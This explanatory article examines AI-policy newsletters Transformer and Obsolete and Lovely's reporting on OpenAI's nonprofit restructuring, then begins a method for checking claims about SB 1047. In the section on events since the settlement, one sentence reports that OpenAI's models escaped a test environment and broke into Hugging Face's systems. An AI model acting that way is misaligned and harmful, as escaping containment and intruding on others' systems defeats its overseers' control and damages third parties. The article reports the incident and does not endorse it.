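# How independent AI-policy newsletters report on frontier AI companies

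## What the newsletters are and who writes them

AI-policy newsletters are small publications that go out by email and usually appear on the web too. They follow what governments do about artificial intelligence and what AI companies do to influence governments. Most of them summarize or discuss news that larger outlets have gathered. Since 2024 a few have also done original reporting, publishing facts from documents, interviews or data that were not public or that nobody had noticed. The two main examples are Transformer, which the former Economist journalist Shakeel Hashim edits, and Obsolete, which the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely writes alone. Both focus mostly on the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

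Neither newsletter has ever had the field to itself. By late 2024 the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal all had reporters on AI, and so did technology outlets such as The Information and The Verge. Hashim nonetheless described two gaps to Filan, in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research. Newsrooms were short of money, so AI reporters had far more stories than hours. And most journalists, in Hashim's experience, did not believe that anyone would soon build AI able to do nearly everything a human can do, while many of the people trying to build it did believe so. Hashim thought the disbelief reasonable, given how often technologists have promised to change the world, but wanted reporters to work through what would follow if the researchers turned out to be right. (Hashim's job at the time included awarding grants to AI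 journalists, so the shortage was also an argument for the job.)

### Three tests

Three criteria distinguish independent AI-policy newsletters from similar publications. Their writers control what is published. Their main subject is policy on frontier labs, including the companies' conduct and the laws and politics around them. Their writers also regularly report facts they found themselves.

Lovely is the only writer of Obsolete. The newsletter's *Original reporting* page lists eleven reported stories from between October 2024 and July 2025. Nine of them are about OpenAI or Anthropic, and one is based on an OpenAI letter that no outlet had reported before.

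Whether Transformer qualifies is less clear. There is little doubt about its subject, since its guide for freelancers lists frontier AI companies among four areas of focus, next to "AI governance, regulation and lobbying". Much of each weekly edition is summary, though, and only some of the longer pieces contain new facts, such as the scoop about the directors of a political group, Innovation Council Action, that *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) relayed. Control is the hardest of the three criteria to judge from outside. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that funds AI reporting mostly with money from the foundation Coefficient Giving, published Transformer until a separation that became public in October 2026. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), funders took no part in choosing stories and did not review them.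 Because this is the newsletter's own account, Transformer passes the test only provisionally.

A weekly news digest, which is how Transformer began, fails the third test however good it is. An analyst's commentary newsletter usually fails it too. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* reproduces a review of the center by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long, widely read commentaries on AI news. In the review, he remarked that there was more tech reporting every day and that finding material was no trouble. Mowshowitz controls his newsletter and knows the subject, but the raw facts mostly come from reporters elsewhere. An advocacy group's bulletin may contain new facts, sometimes very good ones, but it fails on control because the group decides what goes out and the bulletin serves its campaigns.

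The subject test excludes some publications that break news. Fortune (2026) credited Core Memory with reporting what Mira Murati, head of the AI company Thinking Machines, told staff about the dismissal of a cofounder who was returning to OpenAI. But Core Memory covers technology in general, and AI policy is not its main subject. The test also excludes Platformer, whose founder left The Verge in 2020 to show that reporters could live on readers' subscriptions. Platformer is an important precedent for independent newsletters, but its coverage developed around social media platforms.

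### The AI safety community and effective altruism

Much of the argument about these newsletters concerns two groups. The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, advocates and donors who give priority to reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as a system escaping its developers' control or helping someone make a biological weapon. Effective altruism is a broader movement whose members try to do the most good with a given amount of money or work. They tend to compare causes by how large a problem is, how many people already work on it and how much extra effort would help. This reasoning has led some to work on malaria prevention and others on the treatment of farm animals. It has led many to AI, because a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity would be among the largest possible problems, and for years few people worked on preventing one. The two groups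 share people and, even more, donors, but plenty of effective altruists don't work on AI, and a researcher can work on AI safety without any interest in effective altruism.

Both groups have opponents. Some scholars of AI's present harms, such as discrimination, hold that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from those harms. Others object to the funding and how widely it reaches. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported that critics of effective altruism had increasingly singled out the Tarbell Center, which replied that a strict firewall separated its funding from its fellows' work. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, called Tarbell "close to the AI safety movement". Tarbell has openly advertised its fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism. Its post there, *Applications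 for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, argued that journalists can lead public debate on AI and hold the major labs to account.

### Transformer

For about a year, Transformer was a private weekly summary that Hashim sent to several hundred people who worked on AI in government, universities and nonprofits. Hashim opened it to the public in 2024. The launch post described it as a quick, comprehensive briefing for policymakers, with occasional articles. It launched with four articles. Three covered Meta's lobbyists, racist and sexist statements by Brian Chau of the group Alliance for the Future, and the departure of safety-minded staff from OpenAI. The fourth was an opinion piece on the quarrel between people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about catastrophe. Hashim thought the quarrel suited the big technology companies very well.

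In the same post, Hashim called the newsletter "unashamedly opinionated", like The Economist, and disclosed a past job as head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Hashim told Filan that most items in the weekly edition got about a sentence, enough for a busy reader to learn what had happened, with a link for anyone who wanted more. The newsletter's original reporting grew alongside the weekly edition. Hashim covered the lobbying against SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from large AI models, and worked with Lovely on an article about misleading claims by two of the bill's opponents, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

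In April 2025, just under a year after the launch, Transformer (2025) advertised for a managing editor and a reporter. The advertisement contains the fullest early description of the readership: senior officials in the US and British governments, leaders at every major AI company, and people at think tanks and media organizations. It also lists eight outlets that had cited the newsletter, including the New York Times, Politico and TechCrunch. These are an employer's claims to prospective staff, made without readership figures. The advertisement divides Transformer's coverage into the weekly briefing, quick analysis of the news, and features and explainers. It has no separate category for investigations, although Hashim mentions exclusive stories with some pride. At that stage, the newsletter did original reporting when the chance arose.

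When Transformer relaunched in September 2025, Hashim wrote in the announcement that the weekly newsletter, until then mostly the work of one person, was expanding into a publication with a team of reporters and editors. Jasper Jackson joined as managing editor from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom. Celia Ford, a neuroscientist by training who had written for Vox and Wired, became the San Francisco Bay Area reporter. She began by covering the fight over SB 53, the California bill that became a law requiring large AI developers to publish safety information. Jamie Condliffe, formerly of the New York Times, took charge of a new section for outside opinion. The first articles also included freelance pieces by Jonathan Stein on tracking the location of AI chips and by James Ball on AI's environmental impact.

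Veronica Irwin joined Transformer as senior AI policy reporter in February 2026. Roush (2026) reports in *Transformer hires Irwin as senior AI policy reporter* that she had freelanced for most of the previous seven years and had covered cryptocurrency regulation. Irwin, Hashim and Condliffe had all worked for Protocol, a technology news site, so the staff came largely from ordinary technology journalism, regardless of who funded their salaries.

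Transformer's readership has grown more slowly than its staff. Under the 2025 advertisement, the new managing editor was to help bring the list to 40,000 subscribers within a year. In April 2026, nine months after the job's planned starting date, Transformer's *We're hiring a Head of Audience* (2026) reported over 11,000 subscribers, with particular growth in Washington, and set a goal of more than 20,000 by the end of the year. The April count appears to be the latest public one. It is small for general news, but a publication for decision-makers can matter with few subscribers if they are the right people. The 2026 advertisement describes a newsroom of four journalists, all of whom were still writing in the second half of the year. Jackson, Ford and Irwin signed the weekly briefing of 28 August, *Think people hate AI now?* (2026), and Irwin, Hashim and Ford signed the one of 6 November.

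Transformer's editors believe there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing AI that would radically reshape it, and some chance that such AI would put society at risk, according to the newsletter's about page. They don't claim to know how likely this is or when it might happen. This outlook shapes what they commission. They tell freelancers that they weigh a story's importance, its neglect by other outlets, its relevance to policy, and what would follow if AI systems became even more powerful. Effective altruists also use importance and neglect to choose causes. The resemblance helps explain why a lab's broken safety promise is more likely to lead the newsletter than, say, a lawsuit over a chatbot's use of song lyrics, though it doesn't make any particular article wrong.

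Hashim's commentary goes further than the stated outlook. In *A deal not worth making*, Hashim advised "safetyists", the people who want rules against catastrophic AI risk, to "show some backbone and keep fighting" over federal law. The staff features are less partisan in form. In one week of 2026, Irwin's *A secret AI framework won’t work* listed an article by Ford on a training camp for AI safety influencers alongside Hashim's argument for solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, before anyone trains more powerful ones. Transformer's readers therefore get reporting on the AI safety community and advocacy for some of its aims in the same email.

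### Obsolete

Lovely is a freelance journalist who sells articles to magazines and also runs Obsolete. The site has a separate section for writing published elsewhere, and some of the newsletter's posts do little more than announce an article in another publication. A December 2025 post announced a piece for MIT Technology Review that included interviews with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, and an August 2026 post announced one for TIME.

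The dates and headlines of Lovely's reported stories show the turn toward exclusives. In October 2024 Lovely covered the resignation of Miles Brundage and the end of the OpenAI team he led, which studied the world's readiness for very powerful AI. Over the next five months Lovely published an essay on whether Big Tech had invented the fear of AI doom and two explanations of Elon Musk's legal and financial moves against OpenAI. The pace then picked up, with seven of the eleven stories on Lovely's page dating from the fifteen weeks between 15 April and 25 July 2025. "Breaking" first appears in a headline there in April, above a story on the sudden exit of a senior OpenAI official responsible for catastrophic risk. "Exclusive" appears twice in May, once for the previously unreported OpenAI letter and once for a story on Anthropic's retreat from earlier safety commitments.

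Obsolete nearly stopped publishing after a post on 28 October 2025 about the end of OpenAI's nonprofit structure. Lovely's archive has only one entry between that day and 9 April 2026, a post announcing the MIT Technology Review article. The April post said that a book was coming, also titled *Obsolete*, about the effort to make people obsolete and how to stop it. Nine more posts followed by 30 September, when Lovely announced that the book was on sale. Judging by their headlines, most are commentary. Several discuss events that others reported first, and none is labeled "exclusive". They also state Lovely's views more plainly than earlier posts did. A July 2026 post argued that people should stop their own obsolescence, not merely slow it, which is a stronger position than any in Transformer's statement of its outlook.

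Obsolete's audience is difficult to measure. Its archive shows likes, but these are a poor guide to readership. Transformer's briefing of 6 November 2026 showed five likes, although it went to a list that had passed 11,000 subscribers months earlier. Obsolete's June 2026 post against Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry's finances, had 131 likes, while most of its other posts that year had fewer than twenty.

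### A solo writer and a small newsroom

Transformer's weekly briefings carried only Hashim's byline in May and June 2025, but a year later three people commonly shared the work. This change makes it easier to compare single-author newsletters with those written by a team.

A writer working alone can publish very quickly because nobody else has to approve the text. Lovely published three stories about OpenAI within nine days in April 2025, and the two exclusives in May, on different companies, five days apart. But a lone writer has trouble keeping up when a second story breaks before the first is finished. A team can divide the work, so that one reporter follows Congress while another reads technical papers. For example, in an article published on 8 April, Ford used Anthropic's 244-page report on its Claude Mythos model to explain how the company could call it both its best-aligned model and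 probably its riskiest (Transformer, 2026). Lovely has handled the problem of range by specializing. The site has a section on OpenAI's restructuring, and a writer who reads one company's legal papers month after month may notice a change of wording that a generalist would miss.

The newsroom has a clearer advantage in editing. Jackson edits both staff and freelancers. Transformer's rules require reporters to put criticism to its subject before publication and report the answer. When an email contains a serious error, a later edition must also carry the correction. Written rules don't show how carefully people follow them, but an aggrieved company or reader can cite them. A solo writer has no colleague whose job is to question the draft. Lovely can get that scrutiny from an editor at TIME or MIT Technology Review, but only by publishing the story there.

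Having a staff also affects how regularly a newsletter appears. Hashim's solo briefings skipped a week between 16 and 30 May 2025, and the full team took a week off for a retreat in November 2026, so a staff does not guarantee an edition every week. But it can publish while an editor is away, as it did on 28 August 2026. Obsolete had nobody to take over when Lovely's attention went elsewhere, and it published nothing from mid-December 2025 to early April 2026.

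## Reading the documents on OpenAI's restructuring

Lovely reported repeatedly in 2025 on OpenAI's attempt to change its legal form. *Reporting on OpenAI's restructuring* lists seven of these pieces, dated from 10 February to 28 October. They rely mostly on public material, such as a court ruling, company announcements and the financial press, but one reveals a letter from OpenAI's lawyers to a regulator.

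### The nonprofit and the company beneath it

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019, as the legal scholar Rose Chan Loui recounts in ProMarket, the board decided that donations would not pay for the research and created a company that could take investors' money, under the nonprofit's complete control. Investors' profits were capped, for some at 100 times their stake, and anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, and OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built.

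In November 2023 the board used its control to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days after employees and investors revolted. Investors reportedly wanted to prevent this from happening again. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects. Under the plan, the PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a shareholder and run a charity program in health care, education and science.

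Two elected officials, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, could block OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that do business or hold assets in his state, including those from other states. That power is the legal basis of the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement that ended his review. Members of the public generally can't sue a charity for straying from its purpose, so much of the argument over OpenAI went into letters to these two offices. Reporters who wanted to know exactly what the company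 was proposing had to obtain those letters.

### A bid and a ruling

The Wall Street Journal reported on 10 February 2025 that a group led by Elon Musk, the OpenAI cofounder who now ran the competitor xAI, had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. Altman refused at once. Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* that even an offer unlikely to succeed could cost OpenAI a lot of money. A nonprofit that gave up control had to receive fair payment for it, and the attorneys general would look at the price. The Information had reported in October 2024 that the nonprofit would get at least a quarter of the new company, a stake then worth $37.5 billion. The Financial Times had more recently put the payment at about $30 billion.

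Lovely then estimated the value of control alone. Buyers typically pay a premium of 20 to 30 percent of a company's value for control, and sometimes as much as 70 percent. OpenAI was in talks to raise money at a valuation of up to $300 billion, which would put the premium between $60 billion and $210 billion. Even the low end was double the Financial Times figure of $30 billion. Musk's group had named a firm price three times that figure and promised to match any higher bid, so if the nonprofit's board accepted $30 billion, it would have to explain why it had rejected Musk's offer.

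The estimate is rough because Musk's offer covered both control and the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps, so it doesn't put a price on control alone. The usual premium also gives a range of $60 to $90 billion, well short of $210 billion. In the podcast *Elon tries to crash OpenAI's party*, Chan Loui said a similar view of the bid was common, namely that it would force OpenAI to pay closer to $100 billion to convert. It is hard to see a lasting effect from the bid, though, since the nonprofit ended up with 26 percent of the new company, close to the share The Information had reported four months before Musk bid.

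On 4 March Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk a preliminary injunction, which would have frozen the restructuring until trial. News outlets called it a defeat for him, but Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* pointed to a passage in the 16-page ruling that favored him. Musk argued that his gifts of $44 million had created a charitable trust, which would oblige OpenAI to remain a nonprofit. The judge said it was a "toss-up" whether the gifts had created a trust, since there was no written agreement, but added that if a trust did exist, "the balance of equities would certainly tip towards plaintiffs". Lovely took her to mean that an injunction would have been justified if Musk had clearly had standing, the right to bring the case at all.

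This goes further than the judge did. The balance of equities compares the hardship each side would suffer, and it is only one of the factors a judge weighs before granting an injunction. Lovely also relied heavily on two people. Michael Dorff, who runs a business law institute at UCLA, called the ruling "a big win for Musk", and an anonymous former OpenAI employee put Musk's chances above 75 percent if he had standing. Not every headline had missed the point. NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025) had appeared a day earlier with a similar but more cautious reading from the Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest, who thought the judge saw a possible flaw in OpenAI's plan and wanted more evidence.

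Lovely was right to direct readers to the attorneys general, who unquestionably had standing and whose role the judge had emphasized. Musk's own case ended because a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and the judge adopted that advisory finding. The March piece had not considered this issue. According to The Deep Dive's *What Elon Musk’s OpenAI Lawsuit Loss Really Means*, the jury did not endorse OpenAI's transformation, because it decided only whether Musk still had time to sue.

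### The plan and its opponents

Lovely relied less on documents and more on interviews for the longest of the spring pieces, Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*. OpenAI had just convened a commission to advise it on charitable spending. The commission's members had long records in California's civil rights, health and labor organizations, but Lovely found no clear experience in AI governance among them. A former OpenAI employee called the commission "pandering" to the state's nonprofits and its attorney general. Orson Aguilar, who helped lead a coalition of about 50 California organizations opposed to the restructuring, agreed with that description.

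For the piece, Lovely checked OpenAI's directors against securities filings, news reports and the business database Crunchbase, and concluded that at least seven of the ten, or their spouses, had significant investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. Such investments don't prove that a director would favor investors over the mission. Lovely named only one of the seven in the text, the chairman Bret Taylor. His startup bought services from OpenAI, and he had promised to recuse himself where he had a conflict.

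Lovely also noticed that the plan's opponents disagreed about money. Aguilar's coalition wanted an official valuation of the nonprofit's assets. The former employee thought no price could be fair. He or she compared OpenAI's nonprofit to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology that controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943. Dorff couldn't think of a sum that would serve the mission better than control of the leading AI company, and Chan Loui called the nonprofit's position "priceless".

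OpenAI was in a hurry because its investors had set deadlines. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the company would have to return $20 billion if it did not convert by the end of 2025, and investors could reclaim another $6.6 billion, with interest, if it had not done so by October 2026. Dorff thought OpenAI could meet the earlier deadline only by settling with everybody, including Musk, but the company met it without settling with Musk.

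On 23 April Obsolete published a story, with "Breaking" in the headline, about an open letter to both attorneys general from former OpenAI employees, Nobel laureates and others. ProMarket (2025) summarized the letter's argument that the plan threatened OpenAI's founding purpose, that the company had not explained how the plan would advance that purpose, and that the plan would remove safeguards that held the company to it. Open letters are meant to be widely read, so the story was quick reporting more than a discovery. But the group behind the letter, Not For Private Gain, later produced detailed legal analyses, which Lovely drew on in the later pieces.

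### The May announcement

On 5 May OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, O'Brien and Beaty (2025) described this as a reversal. Axios (2025), in *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation*, took it as a sign that the plan for an independent company was over.

Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* came out the same day and was warier. Lovely had noticed that Altman's letter to staff mentioned moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Normal stock has no ceiling on returns, so the profit caps would probably be removed. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many companies. Lovely thought this made little sense, because if OpenAI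 no longer expected enormous profits, the caps would never take effect and investors would have no reason to fight them. Another possible reason for removing the caps is that investors dislike complicated shares. Lovely found that hard to believe, but OpenAI's lawyers gave Bonta this reason ten days later.

Other journalists had doubts too. The next day in Fortune, Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI’s retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, asked whether the nonprofit would have any real say over the new company, and whether new investors could dilute its votes, a danger Lovely had not raised. Axios, in *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), judged that Altman had got partway to his goal. Lovely went further than both by making four predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. Lovely's piece ends with thanks to two people for their edits,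 so a solo newsletter can still get outside editing.

### The letter to California's attorney general

Aguilar's coalition had petitioned Bonta on 9 April to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Lawyers from two firms sent Bonta OpenAI's 13-page reply, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), on 15 May. Aguilar forwarded it to Lovely, complaining that OpenAI was now implying that the coalition worked with Musk. Lovely (2025) quoted the complaint in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, so readers could see that an opponent of OpenAI had supplied the letter. OpenAI did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

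That mild title comes from the Effective Altruism Forum, where Lovely reposted the story. The headline on Obsolete was "OpenAI Admitted its Nonprofit Board is About to Have a Lot Less Power". The lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would retain control, and they called the change "a continuation and evolution" of a mission-driven nonprofit. They did not admit that the board would lose power. Lovely inferred that from several passages in their letter, some of which support it much better than others.

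Bloomberg had recently left open whether the nonprofit could dismiss the new company's directors. OpenAI's lawyers now told Bonta that the nonprofit alone would appoint them and could dismiss them at any time and for any reason. This was new, and fairly good news for OpenAI's critics. Lovely reported that the nonprofit could dismiss directors but left out the end of the same sentence, where the lawyers promised that any sale of the company or change to its mission would need the nonprofit's consent. This is a serious omission in a story about how much power the board would keep.

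Lovely's argument about the directors' duties was stronger. The lawyers told Bonta that the PBC's directors would have to balance OpenAI's mission, the interests of people the company affects and the interests of shareholders. They presented this as an advantage, because it would give investors accountability and a "recognizable capital structure". Lovely saw it as a demotion of the mission, which had come before profit under the old operating agreement. Managers who delayed a product for safety's sake were doing what that agreement required, but under the new rule they would also have to weigh shareholders' losses. The nonprofit could dismiss directors but couldn't change their legal duties while they served.

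A change in duties also affects who can enforce the mission. An attorney general can take a charity's directors to court for neglecting its purpose, but a PBC isn't a charity. If the nonprofit's board can only appoint and dismiss the PBC's directors, the attorney general can only challenge how it appoints and dismisses them. Inside the PBC, only shareholders have a right to sue over the public purpose. Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain told Lovely that this moved enforcement from public servants to "self interested shareholders". Lovely added that legal scholars found no case in which a court had held a Delaware PBC liable for failing its mission. This is limited evidence that enforcement would be weak, since Delaware has had PBCs only since 2013 and the nonprofit would itself be a large shareholder with a right to sue. Still, a nonprofit board that shares its members with the company's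 board is unlikely to sue.

This argument had been public for several days. Not For Private Gain made it in a follow-up letter to the attorneys general on 12 May, and the three-way balance is in Delaware's statute. The exclusive added confirmation from OpenAI's lawyers, who had told a regulator that the ordinary rule for PBCs would apply and had not offered to put the mission first.

In the passage that Lovely returned to in October, the lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Lovely put this down to the company's "unusual governance structure" at first, and to its "nonprofit governance structure" in the October piece. But a complaint about equity is different from one about governance, because an investor may dislike capped shares without caring who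 appoints the board. Lovely also thought the passage directly contradicted a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's October 2024 round was oversubscribed, but both can be true, because a company can be offered more money than it wants even after many investors have said no.

Lovely's inference about technology was the weakest. The lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would exchange its economic interests in the old company for shares in the new one and would "enjoy access" to its technology. Lovely took this to suggest that the nonprofit would no longer own or control the technology and would only have a license, like OpenAI's commercial partners. But the lawyers also wrote that the nonprofit had transferred certain assets to the company in 2019 and now held mainly its stakes there, so it probably had little technology of its own left to lose. It did lose the right to govern AGI, which Not For Private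 Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called "a poignant loss".

The letter was also useful because Lovely could compare it with other texts. OpenAI's representatives had emailed coalition members to propose a partnership based on "trust, transparency, and shared goals". But in the letter, the lawyers mentioned Musk nearly twenty times and wrote that the petition's legal positions echoed those of competitors who stood to gain from OpenAI's downfall. They also faulted the petitioners for claiming that OpenAI meant to end the nonprofit's control. Lovely pointed out that this was what the public understood OpenAI's plan to be on 9 April, when the coalition filed its petition.

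The petitioners had written that employees supported Altman in November 2023 because of their financial stakes, and the lawyers called this claim outrageous. Lovely then put the lawyers' denial to a former employee who had signed the letter of support, and the former employee called it "a blatant lie". They said that staff were about to sell shares to investors at the time, and that some had millions of dollars at stake. One anonymous person's account can show that money mattered, but not that it was the only motive, which was the claim the lawyers were rejecting.

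Everyone Lovely quoted on the letter was already against OpenAI's plan or on bad terms with the company. Dorff and Chan Loui, whom Lovely had interviewed for the April piece, don't appear. Either might have asked about the missing consent rights.

### The October terms

On 28 October 2025, both attorneys general announced that, subject to conditions, they would not oppose the restructuring. Obsolete published *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* the same day. The restructuring removed the profit caps. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the PBC, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime backer, received 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

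The conditions partly fixed the weakness that Not For Private Gain and Lovely had described in May. On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, from prices to lobbying, they balance the two as usual. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release, and its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board. OpenAI also agreed to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or to any material cut in its own rights.

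Lovely called the result a relative win on governance and "an enormous loss" on the caps. The same piece also said that the final plan largely gave OpenAI what it had originally wanted, and remarked on how little had changed. These judgments are hard to reconcile. Not For Private Gain compared the outcome with the December 2024 plan point by point and judged it a substantial improvement, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Aguilar's coalition was angrier. It had wanted OpenAI to hand its assets to an independent nonprofit, as had happened with the insurer Blue Cross of California, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Musk's lawyer dismissed the settlement as "a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

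Lovely had also obtained the new company's charter and published it with the piece so that readers could check the terms. Lovely wrote that the nonprofit had sole authority to appoint and remove the PBC's directors, but under the agreements only the power to appoint is exclusive. Not For Private Gain, which had studied OpenAI's corporate filings, explained that other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors can therefore remove a director who seems too devoted to the mission, although the nonprofit chooses the replacement.

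Legal experts had repeatedly told Lovely that the law allowed the restructuring only if it advanced OpenAI's mission. The piece ends with Lovely's suspicion that the decision was really political, because both attorneys general hold elected office and OpenAI had become extremely powerful. This is plausible, but neither official took the case to court, so no judge tested the experts' view of the law.

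### Scoring the predictions

Lovely marked the May predictions in the October piece. The last column of the table takes in evidence up to December 2026.

| Prediction of 5 May 2025 | Lovely's verdict, October 2025 | Verdict now |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stock with unlimited returns will replace the profit caps | True | True |
| OpenAI won't have to repay $26.6 billion, because investors will accept the end of the caps in return | True | True about the money, unproven about the reason |
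| The company will pay the nonprofit tens of billions of dollars for the removal of the caps | False | Too low in dollars, but right at OpenAI's valuation in May |
| The nonprofit will spend most of that money on OpenAI services for charities and governments | Undecided | Undecided, but looking unlikely |

The end of the caps was easy to predict once Altman had promised staff a normal capital structure. The forecast about repayment was riskier. SoftBank, OpenAI's largest recent investor, approved the last $22.5 billion of its investment in October, so the money was safe. The idea that investors agreed because of the caps is a guess, though it fits a remark by SoftBank's finance chief in May that "nothing has really changed" from the firm's point of view.

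Lovely was too severe about the payment to the nonprofit. At the $300 billion valuation of May 2025, a 26 percent stake would have been worth $78 billion, which is within "tens of billions". The stake reached $130 billion because the company's valuation rose to about $500 billion. The prediction's flaw is that nobody has published a price for the caps alone, and the 26 percent stake replaced everything the nonprofit had owned in the old company. The closest thing to compensation for the caps is a warrant, which entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the shares grow at least tenfold in value within 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives a value of $26.8 billion for the Foundation's rights to OpenAI shares at the end of 2025. If those rights are the warrant, Lovely's figure was about right.

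It is too early to judge the forecast about spending. EconoTimes reports that the Foundation gave about $41 million in grants during 2025, roughly 0.025% of its assets. The Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for technical work to make society resilient to AI. Some of that money may well come back to OpenAI as payment for its services, but neither purpose suggests that most of it will.

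### What Obsolete found first

Lovely classifies five of the seven pieces as original reporting, excluding the predictions and the October account. That classification is debatable. The February piece mostly combines figures from the Wall Street Journal, The Information and the Financial Times, and adds calculations based on them. The October account came with a corporate charter that Lovely had obtained and put online. The clearest original findings in the series are the May letter, that charter, the count of directors with business ties to OpenAI, and what former employees told Lovely. The reporting on the bid, the investors' deadlines and the early estimates of the nonprofit's payment came from larger newsrooms.

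### Since the settlement

In June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to sell shares to the public, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). The nonprofit appoints directors through a special class of stock, Class N, a detail that Lovely's October account omits and that the filing has drawn attention to. Under the California Department of Justice's memorandum, the nonprofit keeps control only as long as it holds that stock, which its board may decide to give up. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, called on securities regulators to look into the arrangement because the Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still control the board. Class N also resolves the question Oreskovic asked in May 2025, since new investors can dilute the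 nonprofit's share of the profits without affecting its right to appoint directors.

There is now some evidence of how the nonprofit uses its power. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed and had met no resistance. That counts against the view that the nonprofit's control is only for show, although the reasons for the delays are not public. The same report found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. It also could not establish whether the committee had any part in the decisions that preceded the summer's most serious incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

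The two boards still have mostly the same members. When Lovely reported the settlement, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had led the Not For Private Gain letter, objected that this overlap undermined the nonprofit's power to dismiss directors. The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the settlement's first year, counts nine of the Foundation's eleven directors as sitting on both boards, all except Christiano and Kolter.

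## Checking claims about AI bills, from SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

Reporters can compare a lobbyist's statements with a bill, much as Lovely compared OpenAI's statements with its legal papers. Bills are easier to obtain, but they change. California's SB 1047 went through many versions in seven months, and a statement that was fair in May could be false by July. Reporters therefore have to check a claim against the version that was current when someone made it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) gives the date of each version of SB 1047.

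The checker dates the claim, finds the version of the bill that was current then, and reads the disputed clause together with the bill's definitions, which often give ordinary words an unusual meaning. The checker then considers the response from the bill's author and the speaker's own defense before deciding what to call the claim. A lie is a false statement by someone who knows it is false. The bill's text can show that a claim is false, but rarely that the speaker knew it. A misleading statement can be true word for word and still leave most people believing something untrue. A claim is arguable if a careful reader of the text could hold it.

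### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. According to the June bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the most advanced models of the time had been trained with roughly a tenth of the operations in the main threshold.

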